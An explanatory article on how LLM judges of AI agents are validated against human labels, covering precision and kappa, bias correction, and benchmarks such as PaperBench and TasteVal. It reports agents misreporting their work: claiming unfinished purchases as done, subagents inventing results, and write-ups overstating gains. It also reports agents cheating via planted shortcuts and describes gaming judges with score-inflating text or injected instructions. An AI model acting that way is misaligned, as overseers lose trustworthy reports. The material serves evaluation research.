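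Human labelers also need a convention for what counts as success. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, judge success by whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. They assume that users would forgive an agent for rounding $5.95 to $6, but not for buying a warranty nobody requested. It is less clear whether a user who asked for Resy would accept a table booked through OpenTable. An agent can also do everything right and still be blocked by a login page, so they grade the agent's conduct separately from the outcome.

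### AgentRewardBench and Online-Mind2Web

Two large studies from 2025 tested judges of web agents against human labels. Lù and colleagues compared 12 judges on runs collected from existing benchmarks. Xue and colleagues created a benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, and a judge for it, WebJudge.

| | AgentRewardBench | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1,302, on 351 tasks from five benchmarks | About 1,800, on 300 tasks across 136 live websites |
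| Agents | Four models in a common scaffold | Six complete agents, including OpenAI's Operator |
| Who labelled | Six researchers who work on web agents, usually one per run | At least two people per run, with a third to settle conflicts |
| What the judge saw | For the most precise judge: the agent's reasoning and actions, and a text outline of the final page | The agent's actions and selected screenshots |
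| Main result | 69.8% precision, 83.1% recall | 85.7% agreement with people |

In AgentRewardBench, a second expert labelled only GPT-4o's runs on WebArena. The two experts agreed on whether the agent had succeeded in 89.3% of those runs, but this is weak evidence of how reliable the labels are for the other agents and benchmarks.

No judge in the original study reached 70% precision, so at least three in ten of the runs that each judge passed had failed according to the experts. The benchmarks' own rules had higher precision, 83.8%, but they missed 44% of the successful runs, compared with 17% for the most precise judge. On WebArena, these errors changed the ranking:

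| Agent's model | Experts | GPT-4o judge | WebArena's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The experts scored GPT-4o nine points higher than Qwen2.5-VL, but the judge and the rule-based checks both scored Qwen higher. The judge scored Qwen 19 points higher than the experts did, and GPT-4o 8 points higher.

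Many of the judge's errors came from accepting the agent's account of what had happened. In one run, a user wanted the product in the second row and second column of a page. Qwen opened a product from the first row but wrote that it was in the second, and the judge agreed. In another, the user asked an agent to buy cereal. The agent only put it in the cart, but the judge described a completed purchase. Judges were even worse at detecting side effects. When a judge based on GPT-4o mini flagged a run for side effects, the experts agreed at most 7% of the time.

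Xue and colleagues designed WebJudge to work without the agent's reasoning or closing message, which they found often contained false claims. WebJudge first lists the task's requirements, such as a restaurant's location and minimum rating. It then scores each screenshot for relevance, keeps the most relevant ones, and uses them with the list of actions to decide whether the agent succeeded. The judge from an earlier benchmark, WebVoyager, does read the closing message. When both judges used o4-mini, WebVoyager's agreed with people on 78.7% of runs, seven percentage points less than WebJudge.

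This may help explain why reported success rates on WebVoyager were around 90% for some agents, while Operator, the best agent on Online-Mind2Web, reached 61%. WebVoyager's tasks were also easier. A simple agent that searched Google and opened one of the results solved 51% of a sample of them.

WebJudge, using o4-mini, later reached 82.0% precision on the AgentRewardBench runs, but it was so strict that its estimates of agents' success rates were off by an average of 10.5 points, slightly worse than the estimates from the benchmarks' own rules. With GPT-4o, its precision was only 73.7%, but its estimates were off by 5.9 points. A judge with high precision can therefore be a poor choice for measuring success rates.

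### Precision, recall and kappa

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts and experts find that 300 succeeded. A judge recognises 90% of the successes and wrongly passes 15% of the failures:

| | Experts: success | Experts: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 270 | 105 | 375 |
| Judge fails | 30 | 595 | 625 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The experts confirm 270 of the judge's 375 passes, a precision of 72%, and the judge passes 270 of the 300 successes, a recall of 90%. Its false-positive rate, the share of failures that it passes, is 105 out of 700, or 15%. Some papers use these terms differently. *StructAgent* (2026), for example, reports a false-positive figure of 4.7%, which is 7 wrong passes out of all 150 runs checked, not just the failures.

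Precision depends on how often the agent succeeds. If the agent succeeded 60% of the time, the same judge would have a precision of 90%, because there would be fewer failures to pass by mistake. In *VeriCUA* (2026), a screenshot-based judge wrongly passed 27.9% of failures on OSWorld and 24.8% on ScienceBoard, another computer-use benchmark. Its precision was 68% on OSWorld but only 43% on ScienceBoard, mainly because a smaller share of runs succeeded there.

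Simple agreement can also mislead. If an agent nearly always succeeds, a judge that passes everything will agree with the experts most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose the judge and the experts each pass 90% of runs. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would both pass 81% of runs and both fail 1%, so they would agree on 82% by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. If each had passed half of the runs, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80.

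In the example of 1,000 attempts, agreement is 86.5%, close to WebJudge's result, and kappa is 0.70. Even with this much agreement, the judge's labels give a success rate of 37.5% when the true rate is 30%.

### Correcting a biased success rate

This bias is predictable. Let p be the true success rate, r the judge's recall and f its false-positive rate. The success rate the judge reports, q, is the successes it recognises plus the failures it passes:

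q = rp + f(1 − p)

With the numbers above, q = 0.90 × 0.30 + 0.15 × 0.70 = 0.375. Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (q − f) / (r − f)

This returns (0.375 − 0.15) / (0.90 − 0.15) = 0.30, the true rate. With these error rates, the judge is right on average for an agent that succeeds 60% of the time, but it overestimates weaker agents and underestimates stronger ones. It also shrinks every difference between agents' success rates by a quarter, since r − f is 0.75.

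The correction works only if r and f are right for the agent being evaluated, and Xue and colleagues' results can be used to test this. For each agent, they report how often WebJudge disagreed with people and how far the success rate based on its judgments was from the rate based on theirs. The disagreement rate is the sum of wrong passes and wrong fails, and the gap in success rates is the difference between them, so together they give both error rates.

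For the agent SeeAct, WebJudge with o4-mini recognised about 75% of successes and wrongly marked 10% of failures as successes. Its rates for an agent based on Claude 3.7 were almost the same. WebJudge's labels gave the Claude agent a success rate of 47.3%, nine points below the 56.3% from human labels. Correcting the WebJudge figure with the error rates from SeeAct gives 57.4%, which is 1.1 points above the human figure.

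The same method fails for Operator. WebJudge passed about 17% of Operator's failed runs but only 5% of the failed runs by another agent, Browser Use. It put Operator's success rate at 58.3%, close to the human figure of 61.3%. Correcting this with WebJudge's error rates on Browser Use would raise it to 76%, much further from the human figure. Operator's runs often had more than 100 screenshots, which may have made its failures harder to spot.

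Even with the right rates, the correction makes the result less precise. It divides any random error in q by r − f, and both r and f are estimates. If experts label 50 failed runs and the judge passes 15% of them, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be from 5% to 25%.

### How good judges were in 2026

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison and covers agents that operate phones. Nine graduate students labelled 931 runs, with two to four students labelling each one. Pairs of students agreed on 88.4% of runs on average before discussing their differences. The researchers then combined six judging methods with five models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

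The resulting 30 judges were right on 76% to 91% of runs, and the choice of judge moved some agents by up to 13 places in the rankings. A simple method that showed the judge up to 48 screenshots matched or beat more elaborate ones. Changing the model behind a method shifted its accuracy by 5.6 to 10.5 points. Precision was unrelated to how well a judge ranked agents, but F1, which combines precision and recall, predicted it well.

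The models also erred in opposite directions. Wang and colleagues looked at runs that at least four of five methods had misjudged. With GPT-5-mini, the judges had marked successes as failures in 30 of 48 such runs, while with Qwen2.5-VL they had marked failures as successes in 71 of 78. Replacing one model with the other could therefore change every agent's score even if the agents stayed the same.

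Rosset and colleagues, at Microsoft and Browserbase, report better results for their judge, the Universal Verifier. It writes its grading criteria from the task alone, before it sees the run, so that it can't fit them to what the agent did. It then finds the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and scores the run with and without them, to expose claims that the screenshots don't support. The Universal Verifier wrongly passed 1% to 8% of failed runs, compared with at least 22% for WebJudge and at least 45% for WebVoyager's judge.

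The Universal Verifier's advantage could come partly from its model, GPT-5.2, which is newer than the models the other two judges used. But giving the older judges a newer model helped them only modestly. The result for WebVoyager's judge is a good reason to repeat validations, since this judge had agreed with people 85.3% of the time (kappa 0.70) in its original test on 300 tasks.

Some judges use evidence beyond screenshots. The judge in *VeriCUA* opens the application and inspects its state, which can reveal a setting that no screenshot shows. On OSWorld, this halved the false-positive rate to 13.9%. However, the judge reached a verdict on only 78% of runs, and counting undecided runs as failures automatically lowers the false-positive rate.

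Benchmark creators who test their own judges tend to report the highest agreement. *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests whether phone agents follow a user's preferences, and *CUA-Universe* (2026), which covers 16 desktop applications, both report more than 95%:

| Source | What the judge graded | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 931 phone runs, with 30 judges | 76% to 91% |
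| *StructAgent* | 150 web runs, with WebJudge's method and a newer model | 86.0% |
| *iPrefBench* | Individual criteria in 100 phone runs | 95.7% |
| *CUA-Universe* | 960 desktop runs | 97.0% |

These differences may be real, because judging a run is easier with detailed criteria for each task than with only the instruction. But the creators also chose the tasks, the criteria and the labellers. In *iPrefBench*, only one person labelled each run, so we can't tell how often a second person would have agreed. *StructAgent*'s figure is nearly identical to WebJudge's from 2025, so a newer model doesn't by itself guarantee a better judge.

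### When high agreement is misleading

Evaluators with few expert labels sometimes compare one judge with another instead. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) shows the weakness of this approach. The benchmark gives agents small data-modelling tasks with a planted shortcut that raises the score on the visible test data but not on hidden data. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 judged whether the agent had cheated in each of 1,258 runs. They agreed on 93.6% of runs, with a kappa of 0.87.

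People then labelled 31 runs without seeing the judges' verdicts. On the 25 runs where the people and both judges gave clear answers, each judge matched the people 19 times. The two judges agreed with each other on 23 of these runs, but the people disagreed with both of them on five of those 23. Prasad and colleagues had chosen hard cases, so 19 out of 25 is not an estimate of the judges' overall accuracy. The five shared errors do show that judges can make the same mistakes, which cannot be detected by comparing the judges only with each other.

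Agreement was below average on one of the three tasks, with a kappa of only 0.52. This task had no pattern to learn, so any score well above chance was suspect. Kappa was low because the judges differed on how far above chance a score had to be to count as cheating. One labelled 11.7% of runs as cheating and the other 21.0%. The instructions to the judges probably needed a clearer threshold.

Agreement can also look high when the evaluator measures it on the same examples used to tune the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a judge that rates code quality from 1 to 5. After the judge was tuned on 15 folders of code, its ratings exactly matched the reference ratings for 80% of them, but for only 51.9% of the full set of 54. If the full set includes the 15 used for tuning, the judge matched about 41% of the rest.

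Overfitting may not explain the whole drop. Senior engineers rated the original 15 folders, but a model tuned to imitate the engineers rated the other 39. The judge's ratings may therefore have differed more from the model's than they would have from the engineers'. An exact match on a five-point scale is also harder than agreement on pass or fail.

### What sways a judge

Researchers have found that automated judges tend to favour longer answers when they compare two texts, and that the order of the texts can affect the verdict. Judges can also be lenient about defects that aren't obvious. Wahi's judge gave a program 4 out of 5 for robustness and praised its conventional style, although the program used more and more memory until it crashed. A human expert gave it 1 out of 5.

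The order of the judge's output also matters. Wahi's judge originally gave its score before its reasons, which encourages a model to justify a score it has already chosen. Having it write the reasons first raised exact matches from 42.6% to 51.9%, whereas four rounds of rewriting the grading instructions had not improved agreement. The gain is only five folders, so other evaluators should test the change before relying on it.

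A correct final answer can hide problems earlier in a run. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) cites work by Mohammadi in which judges noticed only 45% of the defects in runs that ended correctly. It also cites a study by Norman and colleagues in which judges gave the same verdict more than 95% of the time when asked again, but were still biased. Asking a judge three times and taking the majority verdict, as Sediqin and colleagues do, reduces random errors but does not remove a consistent bias. A second judge told to challenge the first, as on Terminal-Bench, is more likely to expose that bias.

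Agent tests provide only weak evidence that judges favour agents built on their own model family. Wang and colleagues found no general leniency towards a judge's own family, and Qwen was harsher on its own family's failures. In *BAITBENCH*, the estimated own-family effects were about −1 point for Claude and +3 for GPT, both consistent with zero. Judges may show less favouritism when they mainly read screenshots or test results instead of another model's prose.

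Text that adds nothing of substance to a submission can still change a judge's score. In one of Wahi's systems, a program repeatedly rewrote an agent's instructions to raise the score that a judge gave the agent's explanations of faults in contracts. The rewritten instructions had the agent start every explanation with a stock paragraph full of terms that raised the judge's score. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding faults.

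A submission could also contain instructions to the judge, such as a request to award a pass. In their checklist, Zhu and colleagues ask benchmark creators to design judges that resist such manipulation. Evaluators can test this by adding persuasive text to runs that experts marked as failures and counting how many of the judge's verdicts change. They can also withhold the agent's closing message from the judge, as WebJudge does, or require evidence from the environment for every claim.

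### A protocol for validating a judge

No single study above does everything well, but together they suggest a procedure:

1. Choose labellers who know the subject, and train them on the grading rules. For a web shop this may be any careful user, but an airline's refunds call for someone who knows the policy. Human labels can also be wrong. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), a judge and a person agreed on only 7 of 10 runs for one behaviour, apparently because the person had misread the definition.
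2. Have at least two people label each run separately, without seeing the judge's verdict or the agent's name. Record how often they agree before they discuss anything, and have a third person settle disputes.
3. Label a random sample of runs, then add extra cases where the judge was unsure, where judges disagreed or where the behaviour is rare.
4. Set some labelled runs aside before writing the judge's instructions, and use them only for the final test. If the results lead to changes in the instructions, the next test needs new runs.
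5. Report recall and the false-positive rate for each agent, with margins of error. Publish the four counts behind them too, as *CheckerBench* (2026) does, so that readers can calculate any other measure.
6. Repeat the test after any change to the judge's model or instructions, and when new agents behave differently from those in the sample.

Labellers also need the right information. For *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three experts labelled 100 runs using exactly what the judge had received. This is a fair test of the judge's reasoning, but it can't reveal errors caused by decisive evidence the judge never saw. AgentRewardBench's experts could open the website when the screenshots were not enough. Giving labellers this access for at least part of the sample would catch both reasoning errors and errors caused by missing evidence.

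Adding extra cases makes the sample unrepresentative, so evaluators have to weight the results. Suppose a judge passes 200 of 1,000 runs. Experts check 100 of the passes and find 10 wrong, then check 100 of the fails and find 5 that should have passed. The judge passed 90 of the 95 successes in this sample, an apparent recall of 95%. But each checked pass represents 2 runs and each checked fail represents 8, so across all 1,000 runs the judge passed about 180 successes and missed about 40. Its recall is therefore about 180 out of 220, or 82%, and the agent's success rate is about 22%, compared with the judge's pass rate of 20%.

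*CUA-Universe* used this kind of sample, with 480 runs its judge had accepted and 480 it had rejected. Three people who did not know the judge's scores found 5 wrong acceptances and 25 wrong rejections. The 97.0% agreement in the table above is the weighted figure.

Measuring a judge's error rate for each agent takes many labels. *MM-ToolSandBox* included 20 runs from each of five agent configurations. If a judge is wrong on 2 of 20 runs, its true error rate for that agent could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. *iOSWorld* (2026), another phone benchmark, tested its judge on 128 runs by Claude Opus 4.6, then on 32 runs from each of two other models. Thirty-two runs are enough to catch a judge that fails badly on a new agent, but not to correct a difference of a few points.

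Statistical models can use a limited number of labels more efficiently. AISI's *Science of Evaluations* series includes a framework from July 2025 that can assess a judge's reliability and answer a study's main research question at the same time. An analysis of this kind can treat every verdict, from a person or a judge, as evidence about both the agent and the grader. In a simple version, the log-odds of a pass (the logarithm of the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing) are a sum of three terms:

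log-odds of a pass = agent's ability + grader's leniency + grader's leniency towards that agent

The last term would show whether a judge is too generous to Operator but not to Browser Use. Fitting all the terms together also includes uncertainty about the judge in the comparison between agents. But separating an agent's ability from a judge's leniency towards it requires human labels for some of that agent's runs.

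## PaperBench and open-ended research tasks: grading work without an answer key

PaperBench, which OpenAI released in April 2025, asks agents to reproduce published machine-learning papers. It reports that grading one attempt could take a person tens of hours, whereas a careful person can usually check within minutes whether a web agent booked the right table. PaperBench therefore splits each paper into small requirements that a judge can grade separately. This works because the paper's results are already known. To test whether agents can do new research, evaluators have had to ask experts to judge the work or choose tasks with a measurable score.

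### From requirements to a score

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) uses 20 papers from a leading 2024 machine-learning conference. The agent receives a paper, with clarifications from its authors, and must write the code for the experiments from scratch, along with a script that runs them. When the agent stops, the harness copies its work to a fresh computer and runs the script there, so that numbers the agent typed into a file during its attempt don't count as results.

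The agent may browse the web, but it may not use the original authors' code or any other replication on a list of banned sites. The harness doesn't block these sites, but a program searches the logs for their addresses afterwards, and a person reviews each match. Starace and colleagues disqualified 10 of 646 runs this way. This search can't detect code that the agent copied from an unlisted site or remembered from training. The original code for almost all the papers is online, and Starace and colleagues warn that memorisation may become a problem with later models.

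Each paper has a rubric, a tree of requirements that the researchers wrote with one of the paper's authors. The judge passes or fails only the requirements at the ends of the branches, known as leaves. Every branch then gets the weighted average of the scores below it. Suppose a paper claims that a new training method beats the standard one on three datasets. A very small rubric might have a branch for the method, with a weight of 2, and a branch for the experiment, with a weight of 3:

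| Requirement | Branch | Weight within branch | Share of total score | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The code for the new method is correct | Method | 3 | 30% | Pass |
| The code for the standard method is correct | Method | 1 | 10% | Fail |
| The new method trains on all three datasets | Experiment | 1 | 15% | Pass |
| The new method beats the standard one | Experiment | 3 | 45% | Fail |

The method branch scores 3/4, or 75%, and the experiment branch scores 1/4, or 25%. The total is (2 × 75% + 3 × 25%) / 5 = 45%. The weights reflect how important a requirement is to the paper, not how hard it is to meet.

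PaperBench has the same three types of requirement as this example: whether the code is right, whether it ran, and whether the results match the paper's. This agent would score zero on a rubric that checked only results, even though it wrote and ran the new method correctly. The real rubrics have between 69 and 1,963 leaves, and each paper counts equally towards the benchmark's score, so a typical leaf in the shortest rubric counts about 28 times as much as one in the longest.

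### What the judge's accuracy does not show

The judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, grades each leaf separately after reading the paper and the most relevant files. To check it, Starace and colleagues built JudgeEval, a set of partial replications of five papers that they graded by hand. Across all leaves, the judge's F1 score was 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random guessing. The larger model o1 reached 0.84 but cost $830 per submission, compared with $66 for o3-mini. The researchers estimate that hiring an expert to grade a submission would cost about $1,200.

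The judge's accuracy varied by type of requirement, and so did the scores of the best agent in the main test and of people with machine-learning PhDs or studying for one. The human scores are for the best of three attempts at each of three papers:

| Requirement | Judge's F1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best human attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code is correct | 0.72 | 35.4% | 72.4% |
| Code ran | 0.82 | 1.8% | 20.4% |
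| Results match | 0.94 | 0.7% | 8.9% |

Nearly all of the agent's credit came from the code requirements, which the judge grades least accurately. The judge is most accurate on results, where agents scored almost nothing.

A judge's accuracy on individual leaves is also a poor guide to the accuracy of its total score. In the small rubric above, a judge that wrongly passes only the standard method's code gets three of four leaves right and reports 55% instead of 45%. A judge that wrongly passes only the last requirement also gets three of four right, but it reports 90%. A judge that wrongly passes the standard method's code and wrongly fails the training run gets only two leaves right, but it reports 40%, which is closer to the correct score than either of the others because its two errors partly cancel.

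In a rubric with hundreds of leaves, random mistakes largely cancel out, but a consistent bias doesn't. If a judge graded 83% of met requirements and 83% of unmet ones correctly, an agent that met 10% of the requirements would score about 24%. PaperBench's judge is evidently more accurate than this on weak submissions, since o3-mini's averaged 2.6%. But a missing file is easier for a judge to reject than code that looks right but is wrong.

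Starace and colleagues compare the judge's total score with a human's for only one submission, in an experiment on cheaper grading. They also wrote the JudgeEval replications from scratch or adapted them from the original authors' code, so the replications may not resemble what agents submit. A more useful test would be to have people grade a few dozen real submissions in full, then report how far the judge's totals differ from theirs and whether the agents' ranking changes.

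An agent might also exploit what the judge can't see. When grading results, the judge reads the script, its log and its output files, but not the rest of the source code. A program that only prints the paper's numbers could therefore pass the requirements about results, though it should fail the ones about code. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out loopholes and suggest testing the judge with deliberately deceptive submissions.

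### PaperBench after 2025

PaperBench's original scores are now mainly of historical interest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first with 21.0%, ahead of o1 with 13.2%. Most models stopped early, claiming they had finished or were stuck. When agents had no option to stop early and were told to work step by step, o1 rose to 24.4% while Claude fell to 16.1%, so the ranking depended on the scaffold. On the three papers that people also attempted, the best human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1.

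Some later scores labelled PaperBench come from an easier test. PaperBench Code-Dev skips running the code and grades only the code requirements, which cuts the cost of grading to about $10 per paper. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) used a subset of Code-Dev, with o3-mini as the judge and a limit of one hour per agent. o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev and 24.4% on the full benchmark, and its results on the two versions were only weakly correlated (0.48). Code requirements are also the type that the judge grades worst.

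By 2026, agents could run long series of experiments without help, but it was less clear whether they could decide which experiments to run. A PaperBench rubric can't test this, because whoever writes it needs to know what a correct result looks like before the agent starts.

### Unpublished questions and expert reviewers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as if for the conference. One question, "Personas", was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The other, "TabPFN", was how to build an alarm that detects when a model for spreadsheet-like data becomes less accurate on new data.

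Keeping the questions unpublished limited what information the agents could find. They had full use of a virtual computer and the open web, so they could read related work, but they couldn't look up the findings because nobody had posted them. This control is temporary, because the Personas paper has now come out and future models may learn its contents. Keeping material unpublished also limits what outsiders can check. When the study appeared, the evaluators were still withholding the agent's paper and detailed logs for the question that remained unpublished.

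Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. Each initially had five days, $3,000 for model use and credits for renting GPUs. The evaluators recorded three interventions: they repaired a fault in the scaffold, extended the deadline by one day and asked the agents to make their papers more readable. The repaired scaffold restarted the session whenever the fault recurred, which happened five times for the Personas agent and 14 times for the TabPFN agent. With each restart, the agent lost some of its memory of the work.

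The agents did all of the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nine of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected at least one agent to get stuck in a loop of errors. The lead author of each original paper nevertheless rejected the agent's version:

| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 2 out of 6 ("Reject") | 1 out of 6 ("Strong Reject") |
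| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |
| Main objections | Hand-picked traits; small, poorly justified training data; a measure of success that may be circular; no practical advantage over an existing method | A sweeping negative claim based on a few failed attempts; a recommended alarm that closely copies earlier work; too few tests on real data |

The measurement in Personas may be circular because the agent trained a model on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait partly by counting words from a list associated with it. In TabPFN, the agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal could. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, agreed from experience that the signals the agent had tried don't work, but called the conclusion "a huge leap". Both reviewers found the writing hard to follow, and both papers exceeded the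 conference's page limit.

#### What the logs added

The logs show how the agents ended up with the problems described in the reviews. The Personas agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and never looked for another after that. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Agents on PaperBench had also stopped early.

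The agents also had access to AI reviewers, including one that saw only the finished paper. In about fifteen rounds of revision, this reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats. Both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate. The result therefore does not establish that AI can already judge research better than it can do it.

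Kirgis and colleagues read the model's raw output and the code and found no evidence that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments in the papers. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case. Without the logs, the evaluators would not have known about these errors or how the agents had corrected them.

#### How much two rejections show

A better scaffold or model might have improved the results, so the team repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in the Codex scaffold. This agent found and used a real-world dataset, an improvement on the earlier runs, but it spent its whole budget in just over two days and left little for its main experiments. The team saw most of the same failures, though the study gives no expert scores for this run. The team could not test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities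 in frontier AI research.

The original researchers had months to work on their questions, and the agents had six days. More time probably wouldn't have fixed these two papers, since the agents didn't use all the resources they had and the reviewers objected mainly to their choices. The instructions may have contributed to the poor results, because they required a paper and gave the agents no option to report that they had failed. Two questions are also too few to estimate how often agents would succeed. These agents did badly enough that the verdict was clear, but a borderline paper would have been much harder to interpret.

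### Inventing a method the models had not seen

Epoch AI avoided the need for expert reviewers by comparing agents with a human invention whose benefit it could measure. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes its InnovationEval test, in which agents try to invent a new training technique. The test compares their techniques with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human method in which a model teaches itself from its past mistakes. An agent's score is the share of the human method's gain that its own technique achieves. If the human method improved a model's result by 10 points, for example, a technique that improved it by 1.5 points would score 15%.

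GPT-5.6 Sol reached 15% and Claude Fable 5 reached 2%, although agents ran experiments costing thousands of dollars. Neither model had seen the human method. Fable 5's result may partly reflect limits that Anthropic placed on it, so the gap is weak evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol is better at inventing methods. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. A judge that read only the write-ups could have graded them too generously, whereas a measured gain doesn't depend on how the agent describes its work.

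Two newer models did better but still didn't fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method and could focus on making it work, while GPT-5.6 Sol had to discover a useful technique, so the scores don't measure the same ability. Telling the newer models not to use the method wouldn't solve this, because knowing which kind of idea succeeds would narrow their search even if they tried to obey. Evaluators also can't subtract the benefit of this knowledge, because they have no results for the same models without it.

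To compare models fairly, evaluators need to test all of them, including the older ones, on a method that none has seen. If the older models don't attempt the same method, a difference in scores could mean that the new method was easier or harder to match. As with LiveBrowseComp's questions, evaluators would need a new method for each generation of models.

### TasteVal: separating the choice of experiments from the coding

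An agent can fail at research because it chooses bad experiments or because it codes good ones badly. Jaffe and Sherburn, who had earlier helped create PaperBench, designed *TasteVal* (2026) to test only how well a model chooses experiments. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes experiments and interprets the results but can't write or run experiment code. A fixed agent based on Claude Opus 4.8, called the Coder, runs the experiments and reports back. It isn't told whether the Researcher is a person or a model.

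TasteVal has eight private tasks, including selecting training data and making models resist malicious prompts. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one high-end GPU and up to 120 hours overall. The Researcher sees scores on a practice set, but the final grade comes from a test set that only the Coder can access. One monitor checks the Researcher's requests, and another checks the Coder's reports before the Researcher reads them.

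The main measure is how much computing a model needs to match an expert. If the expert's final score took 40 hours and the model reached it in 20, the model gets a multiplier of 2. If the model's final score is lower than the expert's, the comparison uses the model's score instead, and the multiplier is below 1. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, with at least two on each task, and used the best attempt as the standard. The experts had the same Coder and budgets as the models and were paid to study the relevant literature before starting.

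Claude Opus 5.5's average multiplier was 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Much of this uncertainty arises because multipliers often differed by orders of magnitude between tasks. Each task also had only a few experts, so one stronger recruit could have raised the standard for comparison.

Separating the two roles could have disadvantaged models by hiding details of the code from them. To check, the researchers had Opus 4.8 do both jobs. Its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it worked through the Coder, a difference well within the margin of error. The separation doesn't seem to have distorted the result much, at least for this model.

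An auditing agent based on Opus 5.5 read every run to look for cheating, and people checked only the submissions it flagged. It flagged none of the official submissions from the newest models. That is encouraging, but it also means that no person checked those submissions, and some of the runs the auditor judged came from Opus 5.5 itself.

A difference between the tasks may explain why TasteVal's result seems at odds with the two rejected papers. In TasteVal, the Researcher gets a fast, reliable score that shows whether an idea worked. The Personas and TabPFN agents were not given a number to improve, and a paper needs a convincing argument as well as a better score. When TasteVal withheld its score on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop was not statistically significant, but it suggests that the models' success depends partly on having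 a clear target. In a sample of 540 official submissions, an AI labeller found none with a genuinely new component, and the best results mostly combined or modified known techniques.

### The limits of expert judgement

Expert reviewers can recognise a good answer that nobody anticipated, but their work is slow and expensive. For PaperBench, the researchers approached 42 authors to find 20 who would help with the rubrics, and each rubric took several weeks. An expert's attempt at a TasteVal task cost $9,123 on average, including pay and computing, compared with $282 for an attempt by Opus 5.5. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers, partly because each review took days and required someone who knew the question well.

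Experts also disagree about research quality. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), researchers compared pairs of AI safety research proposals. Their agreement reached an estimated 77%, but only after they had discussed their differences, and only when counting judgements made with strong confidence. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the experts on 60% of the 92 pairs, which is barely distinguishable from guessing, so an AI judge would be a poor replacement for experts on this kind of question.

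Reviewers who know that an AI wrote a paper may judge it more harshly, or more leniently if they are impressed that it could write one. The reviewers of Personas and TabPFN also had their own answers to the questions and were co-authors of the evaluation. David Africa, who reviewed Personas, said in a side comment that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". Africa added that this comment didn't belong in the review, but the original paper's approach could still have influenced the grade. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some members of the core team already doubted that AI would soon improve itself without limit, and they published the full reviews so that readers could check the reasoning.

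The AI reviewers raised similar objections, which makes it less likely that the rejections were simply prejudice. For less clear-cut papers, evaluators could have independent experts review the agent's work alongside human papers on the same question, without saying which is which, as METR did with SWE-bench patches. The human papers' acceptance rate would show how much of the agent's rejection rate is due to its work and how much to a conference that turns down many good papers. The evaluators would first have to standardise the writing, because reviewers could easily recognise these agents' dense prose.

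## METR's time-horizon tests: human review of suspicious runs

The experts who reviewed the Personas and TabPFN papers had to decide whether the research was any good. METR's time-horizon tests consist mostly of software tasks with automatic graders, so reviewers usually have the narrower job of deciding whether an agent that passed really did the task. They can read only some of the runs, and their verdicts on a few can change the result severalfold.

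### How a few passes move a time horizon

METR introduced the time-horizon measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the agent succeeds half the time. To estimate task lengths, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. The time horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent can work on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

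METR fits a curve to each agent's results, on the assumption that success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. In a simple form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the task's length, h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as t increases. When t equals h, that chance is one half.

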